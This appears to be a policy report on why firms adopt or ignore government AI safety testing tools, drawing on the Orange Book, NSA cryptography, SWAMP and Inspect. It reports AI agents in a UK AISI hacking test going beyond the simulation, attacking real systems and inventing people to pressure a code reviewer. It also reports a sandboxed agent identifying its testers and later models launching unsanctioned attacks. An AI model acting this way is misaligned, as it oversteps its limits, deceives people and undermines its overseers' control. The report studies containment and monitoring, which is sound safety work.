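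The fund couldn't pay for every proposal that qualified. In 2020, the department approved 38% of proposals and turned down another 21% with qualifying scores.

The law also limits the fund to energy technologies, and laboratory officials complained that this shut out their work on national and homeland security. Lantern would therefore probably be ineligible, though a tool for testing the AI that runs a power grid might qualify. Sandia avoids the restriction by using its licensing royalties to finish promising technologies, including security tools. Its awards are usually smaller than the fund's, but the applications are shorter. A laboratory with little licensing income can't do this on the same scale.

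GAO also criticised the department for not ranking its 79 measures of technology transfer or linking them to its objectives. For example, the department wanted more laboratory staff to take part, but had no target for how many. GAO recommended setting measurable goals and using a few measures to track them.

The department agreed, and in July 2024 it published a plan with metrics for each objective. GAO then closed the recommendation. The plan covered fiscal years 2021 to 2025, so it had only about 14 months left.

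### Would AI coding agents close the gap?

AI coding agents could make some of this work much cheaper. In the ReproBAIT study, agents rebuilt an unpublished molecular design tool for about $13 an attempt. Agents could probably also write a manual, fix bugs or connect a red-teaming program to a new model. The savings depend on how much of the cost is engineering.

Two hypothetical tools would each cost $3 million to finish. The first, a red-teaming program, mostly needs better code. The second, a chemistry test, mostly needs experts to write the questions and check that the scores are valid. Suppose AI agents cut the engineering cost of both by 90%.

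| Cost | Red-teaming program | Chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering before agents | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Validation, pilots and support | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Total before agents | $3 million | $3 million |
| Engineering with agents | $0.25 million | $0.1 million |
| Total with agents | $0.75 million | $2.1 million |

This could change who pays for the red-teaming program. In the earlier licensing example, a large developer would pay up to $1 million for such a tool, so at $750,000 it could finish the tool for its own use, with no grant or exclusive licence. The chemistry test would still cost far more than any one developer would pay. Most of the remaining cost of both tools is for non-engineering work.

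Some of that work may get cheaper too, since agents can run tests and answer users' questions. But a company still has to decide whether to believe the results. When METR changed software, for example, it had to compare models' scores in Vivaria and Inspect, and writing the code faster wouldn't have removed that need. Code from an agent may need more checking, because a mistake in a safety test can make a dangerous model look safe.

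The setbacks at Secure Decisions support the same conclusion. A coding agent could probably have fixed the black and white screenshots in an afternoon, but it couldn't have sped up the certification or kept the early partners interested for two years.

Cheaper engineering could also make pilots harder to get. If every laboratory can turn an idea into a working program in a week, laboratories will ask the same few safety teams to try many more programs. Those teams can also use agents and may prefer to build their own tools. A government programme starting now should therefore probably spend less of its money on programmers than Transition to Practice would have needed to, and more on pilots, expert review and data that companies can't get elsewhere.

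## Why firms refuse or adopt government security technology

A safety team that can build its own tools with AI agents needs a reason to use the government's. Many of the government's tools are free, so price is rarely the obstacle. The company also has to consider whether a tool would produce useful information, how much work it would take to install, whether it would delay a product, what would happen after a bad result, and whether to trust its developers.

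### What a free test costs

Firms can benefit from government security work. For example, government testers found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products that both companies thought worth fixing. Integration takes time but is fairly predictable. Apollo Research spent three months trying Inspect before switching to it. Delay can easily outweigh both the benefit and the integration effort in a firm's decision.

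Suppose a hypothetical government test takes $200,000 of a developer's staff time and has a 2% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cost the company $300 million. The expected benefit is $6 million, so the company comes out $5.8 million ahead on average if the test runs alongside other work. But if the test delays the launch by a week, which costs $10 million in profit, the company ends up $4.2 million behind on average and has a reason to skip it.

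The public might prefer the delay. If the same flaw would also cause $700 million of damage to other people, a 2% chance of catching it is worth another $14 million, which is more than the lost week costs. The developer can ignore that $14 million unless somebody makes it pay for the damage.

Liability law can encourage companies to test their products, but it can also discourage them. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a fatal fire in a Pinto. The evidence against the company included its own crash tests, which had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. An AI developer's lawyers might therefore advise against any test that could reveal a problem the engineers can't fix. They would have to weigh that against the risk of looking negligent for skipping a test that competitors run. No AI developer appears to have publicly refused a government test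 on these grounds, though a company that did refuse for this reason probably wouldn't say so.

### The Orange Book

One of the American government's largest attempts to get companies to meet its security standards was the Orange Book, a set of criteria for secure computers that the Defense Department published in August 1983. Lipner (2015) describes it in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, partly from experience. He reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed a project at the computer company Digital Equipment that tried to meet them.

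Originally, the Air Force wanted to keep classified information on computers that people without security clearances also used. For most of the 1970s the government paid researchers and contractors to build such systems, with little effect on commercial products. Towards the end of the decade Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, pushed instead for companies to build the computers and for the government to publish criteria and grade the results. The department set up a centre at the NSA for this in 1981.

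The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. At C2, one of the lower grades, users could decide who read their files, and the computer kept a record of what users did. From B1 upwards, the computer enforced secrecy labels, so a user couldn't pass a secret file to someone without clearance. A1 also required a formal analysis showing that the design matched the security policy. Officials expected companies to start at C2 and move to higher grades as the market grew.

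After years of discussing the criteria with officials, many companies thought they knew what the graders wanted, but IBM turned out to be wrong. An early draft of the criteria had given RACF, IBM's security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, yet in 1984 RACF got only C1. This was apparently because it didn't guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought guaranteeing this would slow the system down too much, although a competing product did so and got a C2 rating.

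Most of the graders had not written the criteria, and the final version omitted the draft's examples of real systems. So companies and graders argued about what the criteria meant on an online forum, which collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In one 1988 entry, "security relevant" covered "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security."

Paperwork also grew, and by the mid-1980s the graders wanted detailed design documents even for the lower grades. Companies hired people to write these documents, which Lipner says served to satisfy the graders and did little to guide the engineers.

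By 1990 companies had completed only 12 evaluations at C2, and three products had a B1 rating. Two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Lipner attributes the shortage of highly rated systems mainly to weak demand. Businesses had no use for secrecy labels, and even the military struggled with them. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system built on the underlying security model, people found it almost unusable. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

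### Digital's cancelled kernel

Digital aimed for the highest grade. In 1981 it began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers. A security kernel is a core program that controls all access to information, and designers try to keep it small enough to check completely. Digital's kernel eventually had almost 50,000 executable statements.

The company had a working prototype by 1984, but full testing with outside users began only in late 1989. By then the computers it ran on were near the end of their life, and customers were moving from large shared machines to individual workstations. To finish sooner, the engineers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. Export controls would have made the kernel hard to sell even to close allies.

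The engineers believed it could get an A1 rating, but Lipner, who managed the group, cancelled it in 1990 because he thought too few customers would buy it. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and a manager who cancels a project has an interest in blaming the market. But Honeywell's experience supports him. Its SCOMP system got an A1 rating but sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with the next grade down.

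Slow evaluation and weak demand made each other worse. A product that spent years in evaluation was expensive and out of date when it went on sale, so customers bought newer, less secure products. Low sales then pushed the price up further. Government buyers also weakened demand by asking for strong security when they invited bids and then waiving the requirement.

An AI developer would face the same problem much sooner, since a model can be out of date within months. UK AISI and OpenAI avoided some of it by testing safeguards during development. But Digital could still have lost money on a better kernel, because the government wanted the technology but wasn't buying enough of it.

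### Clipper, Dual_EC_DRBG, SHA-2 and AES

Orange Book evaluators were slow and sometimes arbitrary, but companies had little reason to suspect them of sabotage. Companies had more reason to be suspicious about cryptography, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. They had to consider whether the agency wanted a particular design to be secure.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design that encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Using the chip was voluntary. Technology companies and civil-liberties groups objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls American officials could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T,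 found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access, so investigators couldn't rely on being able to listen in. Few people outside government bought the chip, and officials gave up on it within a few years.

Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four methods for generating random numbers that NIST recommended in 2006. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the messages. The method was public, but nobody had properly explained where some of its constants came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have chosen them to make the output predictable. In September 2013 newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and later withdrew it.

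Despite the 2007 warning, RSA, a security company, kept the method as the default in one of its products until 2013. Reuters reported that RSA had made it the default under a $10 million contract with the NSA, and RSA denied knowingly using a flawed method. A company's decision to adopt something is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

The NSA also designed SHA-2, which NIST published as a standard in 2002. SHA-2 is a family of hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Its constants come from the square and cube roots of prime numbers, which left its designers little room to hide a weakness. Web browsers, software updates and Bitcoin all use it.

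NIST held an open contest to choose AES, the cipher that would replace the ageing Data Encryption Standard. It invited designs in 1997 and accepted 15 from around the world. The competing teams and other researchers spent the next two years trying to break them. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, that anyone could use without paying royalties. Companies didn't need to rely on NIST's opinion of the winner, because rivals with a strong motive to find flaws had already attacked it in public.

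| Technology | Could outsiders examine it? | Did the government keep special access? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | No, the cipher was secret | Yes, openly | Mostly refused it |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Yes, except for the origin of its constants | Many experts suspect so | Some used it, then dropped it |
| SHA-2 | Yes | No known access | Adopted it widely |
| AES | Yes, and rivals attacked it before NIST chose it | No known access | Adopted it widely |

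The NSA designed both SHA-2 and Clipper, so its involvement alone can't explain why companies adopted SHA-2 but refused Clipper. The successful designs were the ones that outsiders could fully examine and gave the government no known advantage. They also met a need that companies already had. For example, the older cipher's keys had become too short, while Clipper mainly solved a problem for the police. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

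### Where AI tests are different

A government could do some of this for AI by publishing the software that runs a test, as UK AISI does with Inspect, and explaining how it chose the questions and scores the answers. It could also invite developers to look for mistakes in a test before making it official, as NIST did with ciphers.

A government can't be as open about a held-out test such as DualChem as it can about a cipher. A good cipher stays secure when its design is published, because only the key has to be secret, but the test's questions have to stay private. Even if the government released old questions later, as NIST did with TrojAI data, developers would still have to take the current set partly on trust.

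A cipher also lets a company sell privacy to its customers, while a safety test may only give it bad news. An attacker can demonstrate that a cipher is broken, but a test that underestimates a dangerous ability may seem sound until somebody misuses the model.

Running an AI test can also be dangerous. In the hacking test that went wrong at UK AISI, the institute had given agents the internet access a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Later that month AISI published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an attack on a software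 supply chain.

A developer might now hesitate to give the institute a model with its safeguards removed. But the institute reported the incident itself and explained its mistakes in some detail, so developers have more information than they had about Clipper or Dual_EC_DRBG. AI companies have had similar incidents in their own testing, so keeping a model in-house isn't obviously safer.

### Purchasing rules

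Governments can create demand for secure products by requiring their own agencies to use them. In 1987 a federal committee issued a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use computers with a security rating of at least C2. Its slogan was "C2 by '92". The number of completed evaluations then grew markedly, according to Lipner, and most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated. Soon it was hard for a government customer to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 rating.

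The rule worked partly because it required so little. A company could make small improvements to its ordinary product, have it graded and sell the same version to everyone. The higher grades required special products that only the government wanted. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to fundamentally change how companies built computers. He leaves open whether companies would have added the C2 features without the rule.

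The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, could make testing part of how the government buys AI. Its USAi platform lets agencies try chatbots, coding tools and document summarisers. MeriTalk reported that NIST's AI testing centre had agreed to choose and interpret tests for the platform, try out models on real government work, and write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

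This may give developers a reason to care about the centre's tests, since a poor result could lose them federal customers. But the incentive is much weaker than C2 by '92. The stated goal is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence", and the announcement didn't make any particular score a condition of sale. The tests also seem to be mainly about whether a model suits an agency's work, so they might never cover whether it would help someone make a weapon.

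Federal sales are probably a small part of the largest developers' income, so, as with C2, a purchasing rule is more likely to work if a developer can satisfy it once, with the model it sells to everyone. If each agency wanted its own test or a special version of the model, some developers might decide that federal sales weren't worth the effort.

Private companies can set such rules as well. Many websites kept using SHA-1, the predecessor of SHA-2, for years after researchers found weaknesses in it. Large numbers of them switched once browser makers announced that they would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates, which sites use to prove their identity. Cloud companies that sell other developers' models could similarly ask for a standard set of test results before offering a model. They would need to agree on the tests first, and some of them also develop their own models.

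### Laws that require testing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that sell in the EU. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, and document the results. The Act doesn't require them to use Inspect or any other specific product.

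California took a lighter approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that because the companies have much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

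*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published safety policies, out of the 20 that had promised to write one under an agreement that began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The earliest policies all used capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. A company with such a threshold needs a test to determine when a model has crossed it.

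These laws create demand for testing in general, and a government tool gets only a share of it because a developer can use its own test and describe the result. A developer might still choose Inspect because regulators and outside evaluators already know it, which would make the result easier to defend. That advantage is probably greatest for a company without an established testing team.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they have picked. This is true of most of what developers publish, but "entirely" is too strong because the American and British institutes also do voluntary testing. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by a voluntary industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies.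 Because companies would no longer pick their auditors, auditors would have less reason to avoid rigorous tests, including government ones.

Britain has no equivalent law, and UK AISI can't force a company to let it test a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute relies on companies' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of legal powers over access, of independent checks on safety claims, and of evidence of safety before release.

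A power like that would get the government's tests run on more models but, like the voluntary agreements, it wouldn't necessarily get companies to adopt the tools.

### Voluntary guidance

UK AISI says it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), it offered to help the industry work out good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards." It thinks some existing practices have fallen behind, particularly because risks now appear while companies are still developing a model.

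The same month, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published more specific guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might do things nobody told them to do. The practices cover the whole course of an incident, from building controls and watching for unexpected activity to preserving evidence and notifying the government. One is to check and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work.

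A company can choose its own tools for each of the ten practices. For containment, it could use UK AISI's sandboxing software or write its own. Guidance can still create demand for existing tools, because a safety team that has to show its managers how it meets each practice will look for them. The effect would be much stronger if a purchasing contract or an insurance policy required the company to follow the guidance.

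Leading developers want to write more of the rules themselves. In September 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight. The same month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. In October, the White House and some leading companies released a voluntary commitment that *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026)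 describes as a path towards self-regulation.

The companies have a good argument for common rules. In the example at the start of this section, a week's delay cost the developer $10 million. Some of that would be sales lost to competitors, and those losses would shrink if the competitors had to wait too. Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a similar point when they warned of a "race to the bottom".

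An industry body could be an effective route for government tools, since one decision by the body would get several developers to use a test. But it could choose tests that its members expect to pass. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether government testers helped choose the tests and whether the body published the results of models that failed.

### Would a mandate freeze a weak test in place?

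The usual objection to mandatory testing is that the law changes much more slowly than AI. Ziosi and colleagues write that legislators may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

The Orange Book, published in 1983, made the mistake of committing researchers and companies to secrecy labels and formal models that few customers ever used. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial products, and products that had passed an evaluation turned out to be no harder to attack than the others. By then an international scheme, the Common Criteria, was replacing the Orange Book but kept much of its approach. In 2014 the American branch of that scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost.

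Separate national rules can force companies to repeat evaluations. The NSA's centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and some companies had to go through evaluation twice. Governments didn't agree on the Common Criteria until 1999. The think tank CEPA warns that AI companies could face a similar patchwork if every country's institute develops its own standards. A network of nine countries and the European Union is trying to prevent this. It finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared guidance should make results easier to compare, but it doesn't oblige countries to accept each other's tests.

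Supporters of mandates can reply that a rule could require a result instead of naming a test. For example, it could require that a model's safeguards hold up against skilled attackers for a set number of hours. Developers could then use a better attack tool as soon as one appeared. The EU's wording about the state of the art works roughly this way.

The Orange Book required features and documents rather than a particular product, and companies could supply these without making their computers much harder to break into. A rule about resisting attack would have been closer to what the government wanted but harder to judge, because somebody has to decide how skilled the attackers must be and what counts as a success. Broad wording led to years of argument between companies and evaluators. The Common Criteria countries eventually adopted narrow lists of features with a fixed test for each, which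 are easier to apply but cover much less.

Regulators could reduce arguments over which tests satisfy the rule by publishing examples that would, as the Orange Book's early draft did with real computer systems. A government tool could be one example. A small developer could run the tool and know it had complied, while a large one could use its own test if it showed the test was at least as demanding. Each example would need an expiry date, perhaps six months away, so that officials had to check whether it still caught anything before renewing it.

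## Maintaining a tool after release

An expiry date on an approved test only helps if somebody is still updating the test. A program that tests AI models can stop working within weeks because the models and the software around them keep changing, whereas a battery design works the same way years after a laboratory licenses it.

### How AI tests go out of date

To test a commercial model, a program has to send requests in the provider's format, and providers change their formats. A tool's developers therefore have to keep updating it just to keep existing tests working. AISI's *Model Providers* lists 25 built-in connections in Inspect, and any of them can break. According to Safety CLI's copy of Inspect's change log, the developers had to move the Google connection to a different software library when Google released a new generation of models. An earlier entry records smaller repairs, such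 as preventing Inspect from sending empty text to Anthropic's models.

AISI released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on 20 May and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September, an increase of 47 version numbers in 129 days, or roughly one every three days. At that rate, a company that installed Inspect and didn't update it for a year would fall more than 100 versions behind.

Tests also become too easy. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Suppose the hardest task in a test takes an expert eight hours, and the best model can complete one-hour tasks half the time. If that length doubles every four months, the best model a year later will solve the hardest task half the time. Soon afterwards, every leading model will score close to 100%, and the test won't distinguish between them.

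A test's settings may need updating even if its questions are still good. Most tests limit how much computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears. A limit that was generous two years ago might now make a model look weaker than it is.

Inspect, like most programs, also relies on other people's code. When somebody finds a security flaw in that code, Inspect's maintainers have to install a corrected version and check that Inspect still works. This matters more for a testing program than for many others, because it often holds the API keys for a company's model accounts.

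Testing stronger agents also requires a better sandbox. In April 2026 AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows who is testing it might behave differently than it would with a customer.

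### The work of upkeep

For a program that tests agents, regular maintenance would include:

- Connections. Engineers update the program when a provider changes its service or adds a feature.
- Scores. After a big update, somebody reruns old tests to see whether the results have moved, as METR did when it switched to Inspect.
- Tasks. Experts write harder tasks and repair the ones that models have learned to cheat on.
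- Security. Engineers replace flawed dependencies.
- Users. Somebody answers questions and reviews the changes that outsiders offer.
- Containment. Staff reconsider what an agent can reach whenever they test a stronger one.

Funders may find maintenance less attractive than a new test. Generality Labs has asked for donations to maintain the Inspect Evals collection. It says people would otherwise run unmaintained research code from many separate projects.

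An agency can do the work itself, share it with outsiders or hand the tool to an independent foundation.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | If government money stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency keeps control (Dioptra) | The agency | Its officials | Official updates stop, but anyone can copy the public code |
| Agency shares the work (Inspect) | The agency, plus the employers and donors who support outside contributors | The agency and its main partner | Outsiders can continue if somebody pays the few people who do most of the work |
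| Foundation owns the tool (Suricata) | Members, mostly companies | The foundation | The work continues if the other members pay enough |

### Relying on one agency

An agency that keeps control of a tool can fix it quickly and keep it in line with the agency's own needs. The UK AI Security Institute called its Engineering Playbook a "snapshot" of how it tests models and promised to keep updating it. Outsiders who build on the playbook depend on the institute keeping its budget and its interest in the project.

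NIST's AI testing centre is a riskier case. It dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 as the administration shifted its focus to innovation and national security. Losing experienced staff is a more serious problem for a tool than a new name, which need not hurt it, since the British institute kept developing Inspect after its own name change.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a 12 October 2026 report by the news website The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had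 shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

The report relied on unnamed officials, but it fits the Associated Press's November account that staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The change might help the centre get faster decisions. But such a small centre can't easily spare three senior people, and fixing bugs in a shared test is unlikely to be a White House priority. A company that develops a test with the centre could protect itself by getting a written right to maintain the test alone if the centre stops.

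### Inspect's small group of maintainers

Sharing Inspect's development with JJ Allaire's Meridian Labs reduces the risk to users of relying on one agency. If the British government stopped working on Inspect, Meridian would already know the code, and the licence would let Meridian or anyone else continue developing it.

Outsiders also fund some of the upkeep, including METR, whose staff contribute code. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes an engineer paid through donations raised on a funding website. The engineer planned to work for two months but stayed for seven, and the maintainers accepted 56 changes to Inspect and related projects. These included support for a new Google feature, and Meridian based one of its packages on some of the work.

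But even when a project has many contributors, a few people can do most of the work. Earlier figures from Ecosyste.ms, from when Inspect had published 128 versions, show that the 15 most active accounts had proposed 1,316 changes, about three-quarters of them from Allaire and one other developer. People and automated systems were downloading Inspect almost two million times a month, but only two accounts were listed as maintainers. Allaire's account on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, lists 15 projects, including Inspect Evals and tools related to Petri.

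This concentration is common in open-source software and probably helps explain why Inspect's developers could add features overnight. It also means the program could slow down badly if one or two people left. An AI developer that relies on Inspect for release decisions could reduce this risk by paying one of its own engineers to learn the code and help maintain it.

### Suricata's foundation

Suricata monitors computer network traffic for signs of an attack. A non-profit, the Open Information Security Foundation, owns and develops it. The foundation's early funding came from DHS, the Navy's space and warfare command and security companies, according to Dark Reading's *DHS Releases Intrusion Detection Software* (2010). Maughan and colleagues date Suricata's first release to 2009 and say that many of the detection rules and other tools made for Snort, an established rival, also worked with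 Suricata, so users didn't have to start again.

Companies now provide most of the visible support. OISF's *Consortium* lists 11 members, including Amazon's cloud business and Verizon. Members' contributions pay for the foundation's operations and development team. The only government member is ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. DHS, the original sponsor, isn't on the list, so the foundation seems to no longer depend on it.

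Companies pay OISF partly for the licence. Suricata is free under the GNU General Public License, which generally requires a company that distributes a product built on the code to share its own source code on the same terms. In 2021 OISF was offering paying members a separate licence without that requirement, so a security company could build Suricata into a product and keep its own code private.

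A foundation for Inspect couldn't raise money by selling licence exceptions, because Inspect's licence already lets companies keep their changes private. A foundation also couldn't sell exceptions for code that NIST employees wrote, because that code has no copyright in the United States. An agency that hopes to hand a tool to a foundation should consider this before it chooses a licence.

Suricata also helps its members make or protect money, whereas the obvious members of a foundation for safety tests would be the AI developers whose models it tests. They might pay for better logs and sandboxes but resist a harder test. It would probably be better if a foundation owned the testing software and governments or independent evaluators kept control of the questions and passing scores.

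It also helps to find other funders early. Suricata had private money while DHS was still paying. By contrast, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American states and cities defend their networks, had relied on federal support for years. That support ended on 30 September 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025). The centre turned to membership fees, with discounts for local governments that couldn't afford them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the fees had already disrupted its membership.

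### The Software Assurance Marketplace

DHS also funded the Software Assurance Marketplace (SWAMP), which never found a replacement sponsor. SWAMP was a free online service for finding security flaws in code. A developer uploaded a program, chose one or more tools to examine it, and read the results.

Four research institutions, led by the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin, built and ran the Software Assurance Marketplace (SWAMP). The DHS grant was $23.6 million according to *Department of Homeland Security funds project to improve software security* (Schiffer, 2012), or $23.4 million according to *National, shared software assurance facility, ‘SWAMP,’ launches* (Morgridge Institute for Research). *National, Shared Software Assurance Facility, “SWAMP,” to Launch February 3, 2014* (Software Assurance Marketplace, 2014) described a five-year project, but the contract ran from September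 2012 to March 2020.

The final report, Morgridge Institute for Research's *Continuous Software Assurance Through a National Marketplace* (2020), says the service had over 2,870 users, who ran 24,203 assessments. The original grant works out to almost $1,000 per assessment, though it also paid for training and other software. Over six years, the public service scanned close to two billion lines of code, which its original computers could have analysed in about a week at their full capacity of 275 million lines a day. The service did need spare capacity for busy periods, such as when hundreds of students submitted homework.

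The project's own staff gave several reasons why adoption was difficult:

- Many companies didn't want to upload their code, or a list of its weaknesses, to a service that the federal government funded. After press coverage, some people suspected that the government would use SWAMP to steal intellectual property. DHS had to write a letter saying it had no rights or access to the data.
- The website was separate from the software that programmers used every day. The team later built connections to those programs.
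- At first, nobody could register with a Gmail or similar address. The team relaxed this rule after it kept people away.
- The project had expected a core group of users among other DHS-funded researchers who were building tools, but that group never materialised.
- Maintenance took up more and more time. SWAMP eventually supported over 30 tools and 19 versions of Linux. Each tool reported flaws in its own format, so an update to one could force the staff to rewrite the software that translated its results.

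In 2016 the team released SWAMP-in-a-Box, a free version that companies could run on their own computers. This solved much of the trust problem, but it came out more than two and a half years after the website. Raytheon, a defence company, adapted its copy and kept using some commercial tools with it after the project stopped supporting them.

Users also wanted to know whether SWAMP would still exist in a few years. In October 2018, *Software Assurance Marketplace (SWAMP)* (Welch, 2018) still presented plans for more tools and features. The contract ended 17 months later. DHS doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it stopped paying, so it's hard to say how much the low use mattered. In June 2020 GitHub, where many programmers already kept their code, released a free tool that could check several programming languages. The tool came too late to have caused the closure, but SWAMP would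 have had to compete with it.

Some of the work survived. Morgridge kept the software available and offered to host copies for teachers. The team also helped write a common format for reporting flaws, which became an industry standard the month the contract ended. But in November 2025 the Software Assurance Marketplace page on GitHub still described the public service as running with DHS money. If an abandoned AI test had a similarly outdated page, a company could trust a good score without realizing that the attacks in the test were years out of date.

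AI developers would probably be at least as nervous about uploading an unreleased model as SWAMP's users were about uploading code. An agency that wants developers to use its test should therefore start with a version they can run themselves. The agency should also tell them how many years of maintenance it can fund.

### The incident at UK AISI

A company that runs a test locally is responsible for containing the model. Even an experienced government tester can get containment wrong, as UK AISI did in July 2026.

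AISI was comparing two simulated networks on which agents try to solve hacking challenges. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, although most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

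In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the code's reviewer, who rejected it. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts had nearly succeeded and had failed because people were careful.

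The testers had allowed the agents internet access, so the agents hadn't broken out of their sandbox. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI wrote that it had considered this setup an acceptable risk with earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The safety assumptions behind the test had gone out of date, as its questions might have.

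The set-up had other problems. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent unless it went outside the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, because that hadn't seemed necessary earlier. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the unwanted behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked.

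AISI said it would check that each task can be solved within its rules, in addition to monitoring tests as they run and tightening internet access. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. The institute also notified GitHub and other affected parties, and planned an independent review with METR.

These precautions are likely to become more important. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's previous models.

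A company that adopts a government test needs to be able to contain the agent it is testing. A bank, for example, can download the tasks and sandbox software for a hacking test for free, but it still has to decide what the agent can reach, watch what it does and have somebody ready to stop it at any hour. It also has to reconsider those decisions with each new model. A bank that can't do this should probably pay an experienced evaluator to run the test.

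The tool's maintainers can make mistakes less likely by leaving internet access off until a user turns it on. They can also state which models they have tested the containment with, so a user with a stronger model knows to test it again.
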